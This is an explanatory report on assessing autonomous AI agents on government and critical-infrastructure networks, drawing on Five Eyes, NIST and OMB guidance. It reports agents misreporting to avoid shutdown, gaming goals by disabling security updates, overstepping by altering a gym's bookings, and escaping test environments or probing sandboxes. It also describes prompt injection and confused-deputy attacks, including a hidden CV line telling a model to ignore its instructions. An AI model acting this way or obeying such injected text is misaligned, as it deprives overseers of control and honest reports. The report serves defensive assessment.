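# Assessing the risk of autonomous AI systems on government and critical-infrastructure networks

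## What an autonomous AI system on a network is, and why it needs its own assessment

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or a command line. A chatbot only answers a question, but an agent given the same question can look up a record, change it, write to the person concerned and deal with the reply. Government departments, utilities, hospitals and banks are connecting agents to their networks, and someone in each organisation has to judge beforehand what could go wrong and how much freedom to allow the agents.

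In late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Some create sub-agents to handle part of a job, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies published in May 2026. The agencies also report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

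### From a request to an action

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for federal agencies. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model combined with "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text. The scaffolding is ordinary code that feeds text to the model and turns its output into actions. Besides tools, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) lists outside data sources, a memory that carries information between steps or tasks, and planning workflows that break a goal into steps.

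Suppose a technician at a water utility tells an agent that the billing server is running out of disk space and asks it to fix the problem.

1. The scaffolding joins the technician's sentence to the utility's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model writes a short plan and, as its first step, a request to run a disk-usage tool on the server.
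3. The scaffolding passes the request on with a credential, a piece of data that proves what the agent may do. The server checks the credential and returns a listing.
4. The scaffolding adds the listing to the model's text. The model asks for the maintenance handbook (outside data) and finds a note in memory that a colleague once cleared the same disk by deleting old logs.
5. The model writes a command to delete every log older than ninety days. The scaffolding runs it, and the files are gone.
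6. The model reads the result and writes the technician a report.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) depict the exchange between agent and model as a loop in which the agent may fetch tools and data repeatedly before it answers.

Deleting the logs was the only action that changed anything on the network. NIST is concerned with this kind of action, which has lasting effects outside the agent itself. The model produced only text. The scaffolding and the credential allowed that text to take effect, so the natural place for a human check is after the model writes a command and before it is executed. The technician never asked for the logs to be deleted, and an investigator might have wanted them. A different handbook or a different note in memory could have led the model to write a different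 command.

### Capability, access and autonomy

It helps to consider three aspects of an agent's power separately: what its model can work out and get done (capability), which systems and data its permissions let it reach (access), and how much it may do without a person approving each step (autonomy).

A hospital might use an agent to sort incoming letters and draft replies, which a clerk reads and sends. If the hospital also lets the agent edit the appointments database, it can misread a letter and cancel a patient's scan, even though the model is no more capable than before and the clerk still checks every reply. If the hospital instead leaves the database alone but drops the clerk's check, the agent can send out the wrong patient's results before anyone has seen the reply. Even if the hospital changes nothing, the supplier might swap in a stronger model, which may combine a search tool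 and a shared folder to open files that the old model never reached. More generally, ASD's ACSC says that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, and that models may show abilities their designers did not program.

A change of model is the easiest of these changes to miss, because the hospital's own settings stay the same. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from ASD's ACSC, describes an agent as acting over time within goals, constraints and permissions that people set. The institution therefore largely controls access and autonomy, while capability comes mostly from outside. A stronger model may raise some risks and lower others, for example by misreading fewer letters. An approval that names a product but not its model, its permissions or its rules for human approval does not specify much about the system being approved.

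### Least privilege and zero trust

Security engineers already had rules for limiting what a program can do. One is least privilege, which gives a user or program only the privileges its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A privilege is a permission to read, change, delete or run something on a system. Under least privilege, a scheduling agent can see the calendar of the person who asked for a meeting, but no one else's.

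A developer can list in advance what ordinary software will access, but that list is hard to write for an agent. Booth and colleagues ask the public how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment. Organisations may be tempted to grant too much access so that the agent does not stall. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts for that reason, and reviews the permissions only once, when it switches the agent on.

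Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, wherever in the network it comes from. A payroll database built this way checks an agent's identity and permissions at each request, even if the agent runs on a machine in the same internal network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker is already inside, and it counts applications and other non-human entities among the "subjects" whose requests need checking, so the design extends to agents fairly easily. It also prevents a problem that ASD's ACSC describes, where a system checks permissions at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval.

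Such a check cannot show whether an agent with the right credentials is making a permitted request for the right person.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits that gap by hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

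In a December 2025 piece, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sought to correct the comparison many security staff make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack, somebody types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. A database handles instructions and data differently, so developers can prevent the attack by forcing it to treat the form's contents as data. A language model does not separate the two. If a user asks it to assess a job applicant's CV, it receives the request and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, mark untrusted text, or try to detect attacks, but David C argues that these methods impose a distinction the model itself does not make, and that the problem may never go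 away entirely.

This argument is based on how current models work. It is a good reason to distrust any product whose vendor promises to stop prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often an attack succeeds against a particular agent.

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In an example from ASD's ACSC, an insider with no special rights openly asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it. Prompt injection lets an outsider do the same remotely, through instructions placed in an email or a web page.

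David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should use ordinary code, which behaves predictably, to limit the damage a confused model can do, rather than rely on keeping all malicious text away from it. One rule, from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. An agent would then have no privileged tools while reading mail from strangers. If an institution cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

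### How institutions approve software, and what agents change

Institutions normally review the security of new software before allowing it onto a network, rather than taking the vendor's word for it, and a named official then accepts the remaining risk. The US federal government has the most detailed written procedure for this. Every information system that runs for the government needs an Authorization to Operate, and *Authorization to Operate (ATO)*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), explains how that agency grants one. The team behind a system rates it low, moderate or high according to the harm a breach could do, draws a boundary around its components and puts in place the security controls that the rating requires. Testers then try to break in, and the team has 25 days to fix what they find or must file a plan for dealing with it. If an official approves the system,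 the authorisation generally lasts three years or until a major change.

The authorising official's signature matters as much as the tests. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), on which the CMS procedure is based, requires that official to accept the remaining risk personally, without delegating this to another official. Private banks, hospitals and utilities follow their own procedures and have their own regulators, but someone commonly signs off after a review there too.

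The procedure had critics before AI agents arrived. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces reform efforts to around 2013, when officials recognised that they were getting static snapshots of a system's security. Delay also does harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while known fixes waited for approval. The brief deals mainly with the military and relies on practitioners' accounts, and Carroll found no baseline data on how long approvals take. NIST's 2018 framework does provide for continuous monitoring and ongoing authorisation, so the static snapshots result more from how the framework is applied than from its design.

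Agents make assessment harder because they break assumptions that reviewers normally rely on, including that software behaves consistently. A tester who runs an ordinary program twice on the same input expects the same result, but an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions. ASD's ACSC explains that this happens because the model's output is partly random and because the surrounding text or the state of the network may differ. A clean test run is therefore evidence that failures are uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation than in normal use, or reach a goal in a way that nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid reboots.

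Reviewers also assume that they can trace each log entry to an account and the account to a known user. This is harder with an agent, which may serve many people under one identity and pass work to sub-agents. In a procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, while the logs show a trusted agent working as usual. Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. Standards for delegating access exist, but in February 2026 NIST was still collecting views on how to apply them to agents.

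An agent's review can also go out of date without triggering a renewal. Renewal after a "major change" suits software that changes when somebody releases a new version, but an agent's conduct can shift between releases as its memory fills, its tools load new packages, or the supplier updates the model. A user can also give it new work by typing a new prompt. Carroll stresses that a federal authorisation covers particular people and processes as well as technology, for one mission, and that the same software needs a fresh authorisation for another. On that reading, a new prompt could amount to a new mission that the authorisation documents would not record.

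Assessing agents does not require a separate discipline. ASD's ACSC argues that institutions should handle agents within their existing security frameworks, since agents run on the same hardware and networks as everything else. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among respondents to NIST's request that the basic security principles still hold but need adapting. An agent's own assessment can be part of the ordinary approval process if it records the agent's capability, access and autonomy, treats test results as rates, and lists the changes that would reopen the approval decision.

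### Who the assessors are, and what they have to go on

The assessors work for agencies, utilities, hospitals and banks, where a mistake can do more harm than in most offices. A tax or benefits agency holds records that people had to hand over, and those people cannot switch to another agency. A payment error at a bank can spread to other firms. Utilities run operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, and NIST lists equipment damage, casualties and environmental disasters among the possible consequences when these systems fail. At a hospital, an error can cause a patient to miss treatment, and restoring the data from a backup does not undo that harm.

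An assessor in any of these places can start from official guidance and from the laws and standards that bind the institution. A threat model then analyzes the particular network on paper, setting out what could go wrong, through whom and by which path. Controlled tests provide evidence of how agents behave under attack or when a task goes badly, and incident reports record what has already happened. Surveys and outside reviews indicate how ready comparable institutions are. Studies of human oversight help the assessor judge which actions can go ahead without approval, because requiring approval gives no protection if the reviewer agrees to everything. The vendor holds much of the remaining information, including which model is inside the product and when it changes, and an assessor may learn it only if the vendor chooses to disclose it or a contract requires it.

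## The joint guidance of six cyber security agencies

Assessors looking for official advice on agents can start with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. ASD's ACSC wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), describes it as the first guidance specifically on agents from the "Five Eyes", the five countries' intelligence alliance.

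The agencies' guidance is voluntary. CISA (2026) announced "actionable recommendations", and NSA (2026) "encouraged" organisations to adopt them. A disclaimer on the last page declines responsibility for any loss from relying on the document. Crowell & Moring think US procurement rules may incorporate the advice, which would give it more force. Until then, its authority rests on the agencies' experience defending government networks and, presumably, their knowledge of attacks they cannot publish. They offer no data, so the document is best read as expert judgement.

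### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

Privilege comes first because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do, whoever is directing it. Organisations often grant too many permissions at the outset, such as letting an email assistant write to any inbox. Trust between agents then spreads the problem, because an attacker who takes over one agent can also affect any agent that accepts whatever it sends. Attackers can also steal credentials, and an organisation that shares one key among several agents, or never changes it, makes it easy for a thief to pose as any of them. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour may not notice, since the thief appears to be a known agent.

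Design and configuration risks come from mistakes people make when setting up the system. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, so the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account functions. Because little separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker then moves on to those. Each of these mistakes also occurs in ordinary IT, but here the agent links them into a single attack path.

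Behaviour risks can arise without any attacker. An agent may take a shortcut that meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose behind it, as in the earlier example of the server agent that turns off security updates. The agencies also warn that agents may misreport what they did to avoid being shut down, or may hide a vulnerability they have found. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked these risks to a real case in August, after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

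The agencies also classify attacks that manipulate the model, such as prompt injection, as behaviour risks. They include the scenario from the previous section, in which a patching agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request. The agent's privileges are at least as much a cause of that scenario, because the organisation had given it write access across the file system.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. The agencies imagine a group of agents that plan, look things up and act. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes them keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks, until the system runs short of resources. When some steps fail, agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.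 No single bug would explain the outcome. Tool choice is itself a weak point because models rely partly on each tool's description, and the agencies report that models choose persuasively described tools more often.

Accountability risks concern whether an organisation can find the cause of an error after it happens. Suppose a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent each contribute to approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent saw only part of the decision, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which component or design choice was at fault. Recording more does not necessarily help, because agents produce long and repetitive logs, can act faster than people can follow, and may use tools that act outside the area the organisation monitors. Even if poor records did not cause the error, they are likely to make it last longer.

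### The procurement agent

The guidance's longest illustration of privilege risk is the procurement agent introduced earlier. The agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and nobody reviews that access after launch. It approves purchases and corresponds with vendors on its own. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions without checking them.

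An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent approves payments and also changes contracts, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off because the agent has permission for these actions, and the logs look ordinary, which delays discovery.

ASD's ACSC and its partners correctly present this case as a confused deputy, but it involves nearly every class of risk. Reviewing permissions only once is a configuration mistake, the other agents' reliance on the procurement agent is a structural risk, and the innocent-looking logs are an accountability problem. An assessor can therefore use the five classes as questions to ask about one system, but should be wary of adding up separate scores for each class, since the same weakness would count several times.

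The tool was low-risk on its own, but it stopped being low-risk when the organisation connected it to an agent that could approve payments.

### What the agencies ask for at each stage

The guidance lists more than a hundred recommended practices, arranged by stage and by reader. The design practices are mainly for developers, the development practices are for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation practices are for vendors and the organisations that run agents. A hospital that buys a finished product can carry out only some of the practices, but it can ask the vendor about the rest.

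**Design.** The agencies advise developers to give each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, keep a registry of approved agents, and deny access to any agent or key not in it. Administrators can then trace a log entry to one agent and shut that agent out without stopping the others. The agencies also want developers to set in advance the routes an agent's planning may take, and to build in points where a person can interrupt it.

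An appendix lists precautions an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. One is to replace long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is finished. Anyone who steals such a credential has much less time to use it. If an agent needs extra rights for a subtask, the organisation should withdraw them as soon as the subtask ends.

**Development.** Before release, developers should test the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes cannot reach real systems, and through red teaming, in which people or programs attack it with permission. They should repeat their evaluations at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and models. They should also keep earlier versions so that an operator can roll the system back to one that behaved acceptably. Agents may use only approved versions of approved tools and may not change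 their own privileges. The agencies suggest dividing work among roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". If the division is strict, an agent that reads a stranger's email cannot also act on the network.

When deploying an agent, the organisation should draw up a threat model, start with limited access and configure the agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Isolation matters most at this stage because it limits the blast radius, which is everything that can be harmed if one component fails or is taken over. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and running agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs.

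**Operation.** Once an agent is running, a central service should check its identity and permissions on every request, and the agent should supply fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. Staff should monitor the agent's tool calls, memory and privilege changes as well as its final outputs. High-impact actions should wait for human approval, and the system should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

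These controls do not all have the same effect in the two scenarios. Isolation is enough to protect the firewall logs in the patching scenario, because an agent without write access cannot delete them, however convincingly an insider asks.

The procurement case is harder to defend against. Checking every request would not expose the attack, because the agent is genuine and has the permissions it uses. Logs that the agent cannot alter would accurately record activity that looked like normal business. Short-lived credentials would not help much, because the attacker works through the agent while its credentials are valid. Rolling back the software would not recover the money. The organisation would have done better to let the agent prepare payments but not approve them, or to require a person to approve each one. Vetting the tool more carefully might have kept the attacker out, though that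 is less certain.

Several recommended controls depend on a model's judgement. The agencies suggest filters that detect prompt injection, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and agreement among several agents before a moderate-stakes action. They concede that input controls are only a partial remedy, and they warn that a compromised agent can exploit the consensus mechanisms they recommend. If David C is right that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, a second language model has the same weakness as the first. These controls are useful as extra layers, but they are a poor substitute for removing an agent's permissions.

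### The low-risk rule and the high-stakes controls

In the introduction to the guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also report there that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. They later call for both human approval and agreement among several agents before high-stakes actions. Few organisations would need that control if they all followed the low-risk rule literally.

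Separating the institution from the task resolves part of the conflict. An electricity company is critical infrastructure, but an agent that files its meeting notes is doing low-risk work. A task can also be harmless on most days but occasionally require a serious step, such as resetting a system, and a human check on that step is consistent with the rule. Neither point resolves the conflict for an agent that a military mission depends on.

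The agencies conclude by recommending that organisations deploy agents incrementally, starting with low-risk tasks. They endorse graduated autonomy, which means widening an agent's freedom in stages, with each stage depending on how the last one went. They also say that an agent approved for low-risk tasks must not be able to move into riskier work autonomously, a wording that still allows people to move it there deliberately. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise said that organisations should start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope".

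Other summaries are stricter. At the launch, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, and that advice did not mention a later stage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a blog post that New Business reprinted, also advised using agents "only for low-risk tasks", but it spoke of expanding an agent's scope as confidence grows.

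Most of the guidance fits the reading that low risk is the default limit, and that an organisation may exceed it for particular actions once it has the controls and some evidence that they work. The limit still applies to an institution whose agents already exceed it. The agencies do not tell such an institution to withdraw those agents, but it has the most reason to apply the high-stakes controls and to ask whether it needs an agent there at all. The guidance also recommends considering simpler options, including dropping a low-value process.

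The agencies never define "low-risk". They tell operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but set no thresholds. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) came closer to a usable test in its May guidance on cyber defence, which says autonomous actions should be narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. The NCSC has since produced a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (September 2026). The actions it rates least risky often consist of advising a person without changing the system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cautioned that researchers still have to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

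For now, an assessor should probably rate an agent by the worst thing its permissions allow rather than by its stated task. For example, if an agent that summarises pump readings for a water utility can only read the data, a successful prompt injection produces a false summary, which could mislead an operator. If the agent can also change the pump settings, an injection could affect the water supply, even though the stated task is the same.

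### Scenarios without failure rates

All the scenarios in the guidance are hypothetical. The agencies do not report how often agents fail, how often attacks on them succeed, or how much any control reduces either rate. The gym booking and similar cases show that some of the mechanisms are real, but not that they are common.

The lack of figures hardly matters for some decisions. An agent with no route to the payroll database cannot change it, whatever its failure rate, so the case for least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs) does not depend on statistics. Figures matter more when an institution has to decide whether an agent is reliable enough to work without a clerk's approval, or which of a hundred controls to pay for first. The agencies do not rank the controls. They put least privilege in the same list as cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that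 it is running unmodified code, though least privilege is surely more urgent for most organisations.

ASD's ACSC and its partners write that evaluation results can change with minor differences in wording, vary between scenarios and reflect only some of the conditions in real use. They say these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They add that knowledge of actual attacks is also limited, because existing catalogues focus on language models and may miss attacks that only agents make possible.

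The agencies also advise using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more scope, but if the tests are that weak, a good result is little support for more autonomy. A failed test shows that the agent can go wrong in a particular way and justifies cutting its access at once. A pass should count for less, and for least where the next stage would allow something irreversible. The agencies take a similar view in their conclusion, where they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

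### The complaint that agencies cannot comply

Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, argues in the trade publication MeriTalk that few US agencies could do what the guidance asks. He takes its core instruction to be that an organisation must know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and must keep that inventory up to date. He believes most agencies could not produce such an inventory on demand, because agents pick up access that nobody reviews as a whole. An agent may inherit the permissions of a system it connects to, a developer may attach a new tool to solve an immediate problem, and broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access. Six months later, the agent's access may be very different from what an official approved.

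Netskope has an interest in this argument because it sells security products of the general kind that Kovalsky recommends, including tools for seeing and restricting what software connects to. It also sponsored the survey he relies on, in which about a quarter of federal respondents reported good visibility into the channel through which agents act. Kovalsky overstates the guidance's status when he calls knowledge of an agent's reach a "named federal security requirement". The guidance is advisory and does not contain his core instruction in those terms. Its nearest equivalents are the registry of approved agents, which operators should periodically compare with those actually running, and regular audits for changes in privilege.

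A vendor's interest is a reason to check the survey figures, but his account of how access grows is still convincing and closely matches the procurement scenario.

If an agency cannot map an agent's reach, that is a reason not to deploy the agent rather than a flaw in the guidance. In the post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC concluded that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Starting small also makes the mapping more manageable. To approve one agent that begins with no permissions and receives access to two folders, an agency needs to know what is in the folders, who else can write to them and what the agent's tools can do, but it does not need to map its entire network.

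This answer is harder on agencies that already run agents with wide access. They may have to withdraw permissions first and find out afterwards which ones the agents used, which would disrupt the service somewhat. Small institutions can also fairly object, since a rural hospital, for example, is unlikely to build a central service that checks every action by every agent and may have to buy one. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* described a product designed to perform that check. A hospital that cannot afford the product or the staff to run it can still limit its agents to read-only work.

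### Developments since May

The agencies do not appear to have revised the guidance as of early December 2026. New Zealand's page for the document from ASD's ACSC gives only the original date of 1 May. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, from October, refers to it without mentioning a new version, and Biometric Update still treated it as current in November.

Several of the six agencies have added to the joint guidance separately. The Australian Signals Directorate issued a notice in July, after a test in which OpenAI models, with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, got out of their testing environment and into another company's systems. The directorate repeated the May advice unchanged.

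The NCSC went further on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, its interim advice is that organisations should first work out how much autonomy a system needs, should not rely solely on safeguards built into the model, and should block network connections by default where possible for higher-risk uses. The NCSC warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its own sandbox. The May guidance recommends sandboxes and isolation but gives little attention to the possibility that an agent will find its own way out. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model that drives it.

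The May document is still more demanding than the August advice on one point. Biometric Update notes that it calls for a central policy check on every action an agent takes.

In October, CISA and four allied agencies addressed a different kind of failure, in which an organisation runs out of tokens, the units of text by which suppliers measure use of a model. ExecutiveGov reports that attackers can cause this deliberately by flooding a service with automated requests. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case the AI becomes unavailable.

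The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace its August advice, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. For now, an assessor who relies on the May document should also read the August advice, especially when assessing an agent capable enough to look for flaws in its own restrictions.

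## Rules and standards for public bodies and regulated firms

The six agencies' guidance is advisory. Other rules determine whether an institution must assess an agent before connecting it to a network, and few of them mention agents. Security rules apply to an agent because it is software on a network, whatever its purpose. AI rules mostly apply because of the decisions the software influences, so they are more likely to cover an agent that sorts benefit claims than one that maintains the servers that store the claims.

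### The high-impact test for US agencies

The main US policy on government use of AI is the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds executive departments and independent regulators, and covers AI at any level of autonomy. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system and automation that only follows rules people have written.

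The heavier duties apply to high-impact AI, a category that merges two earlier ones for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These are:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
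- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including information marked as sensitive or classified

OMB also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients and deciding benefit claims. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official.

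Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot see the model or its code may query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, costs, effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone within the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment and comments on it. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs the assessment.

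After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for changes, train its operators and maintain human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and users and the public should be able to give feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

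A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.

Pilots have a looser exemption. The Chief AI Officer must certify a pilot, participants should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable. The pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", but OMB sets no numerical limit for either. This restriction suits a tool that advises a few caseworkers better than an agent that can alter a live database, because such an agent could do lasting damage within a month. An agency piloting one would be wise to carry out the testing and impact assessment anyway.

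### What "principal basis" means

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, has explained in detail when AI output counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. Its director, Kupor (2026), writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the test is "functional, not formal", so an agency should identify the actual justification for a decision. If an official reads an applicant's documents, compares them with the job's requirements and would reach the same result from the documents themselves, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, that output is a principal basis, even if the written procedure includes a human review.

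Kupor's memo concerns hiring. OPM consulted OMB on it, but its assessments are OPM's own, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. The memo is also meant to encourage the use of AI. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, as saying it should help "overly cautious" agencies that had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

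Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. He noted that agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly. His concern is reasonable, because reading the AI's summary first may influence how an official interprets the documents, and a file can record a cursory review as an independent one. Kupor's test is at least stricter than the agencies' reasoning, since it depends on what the official did.

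Under both approaches, an agent that acts without approval likely counts as high-impact, because it carries out its own output and no official separately justifies the action. Adding an approval step changes this only if the approver examines the evidence. A security officer who reads the agent's explanation for blocking an account, but not the login records behind it, has probably not done enough.

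### An agent that only administers a network

An AI agent at a federal agency might install patches, change firewall rules and disable accounts that seem compromised, without approval. Its output is clearly the principal basis for these actions, so the remaining test is whether the actions significantly affect a listed interest.

Network agents are not high-impact as a class under OMB's rules, but particular permissions can make an agent high-impact. Permission to restart a print server does not. Disabling a claimant's login may cut off a critical government service, and OMB presumes that controlling access to IT systems for benefits is high-impact. Changing the firewall on a network that operates a dam's gates could affect critical infrastructure, and searching staff mailboxes for malware could affect privacy. OMB recognises that risks can also arise when AI performs a background task or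 silently declines to act, so an agency cannot dismiss those risks just because nobody noticed a decision.

The harder case is an agent that normally does harmless work but could cause harm by mistake. An agent that frees disk space, for example, could take a benefits system offline by deleting the wrong files. OMB's presumed list refers to "use or expected use", which suggests that an accidental outage would not count. But OMB also advises agencies to consider an output's potential risks, and the deletion is an action with a significant effect. Since the text supports either reading, the safer course, as with the low-risk rule in the joint guidance, is to base the decision on the worst action the permissions allow and record the reasons. The agency should revisit the decision when it adds a permission or the vendor changes the model, because either could be a "significant modification",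 OMB's term for a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading.

An agent outside the high-impact category must still be part of a system with an Authorization to Operate, because M-25-21 does not replace the general federal rules on information systems. But that authorisation does not give a locked-out claimant a way to appeal.

Federal agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, and in August 2026 the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained when AI material becomes such a record. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists five common uses of AI, including summarising documents and drafting text, but acting on systems is not among them. NARA looks at whether an agency relies on the material in decisions or uses it to conduct official business. A log of an agent's changes to benefit records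 would probably qualify, so an agency should settle this before it lets an agent clear old logs.

### NIST's unfinished work on agents

Federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. It hoped to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October.

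NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* has progressed slowly. As of 20 October 2026, it offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, dating from January, and both agent overlays were still proposals. The project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), was renamed COSIS because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not limit the overlays to more powerful systems.

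NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, is broader. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative prioritizes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the initiative's work is not binding, but that NIST frameworks often influence procurement and financial supervisors' expectations.

The work on identity has produced the most since April. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 responses, which NIST drew on for an August blog post, *Back to the Future*. In it, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe organisations repeating old mistakes with agents. Staff let agents use their passwords, so a log cannot show whether a person or an agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. Other agents run under a user's local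 account and can reach everything that user can. An agent can also ask its user for more information partway through a task, and a badly designed one may collect passwords this way.

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that much of the remedy already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, can support credentials that expire quickly and work only for a specified purpose. An assessor can ask for these without waiting for a standard for AI agents.

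In October NIST followed with ten design principles. Judging by Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they largely match the six agencies' advice on separate identities, limited access and tamper-proof logs, and NIST also calls for each agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

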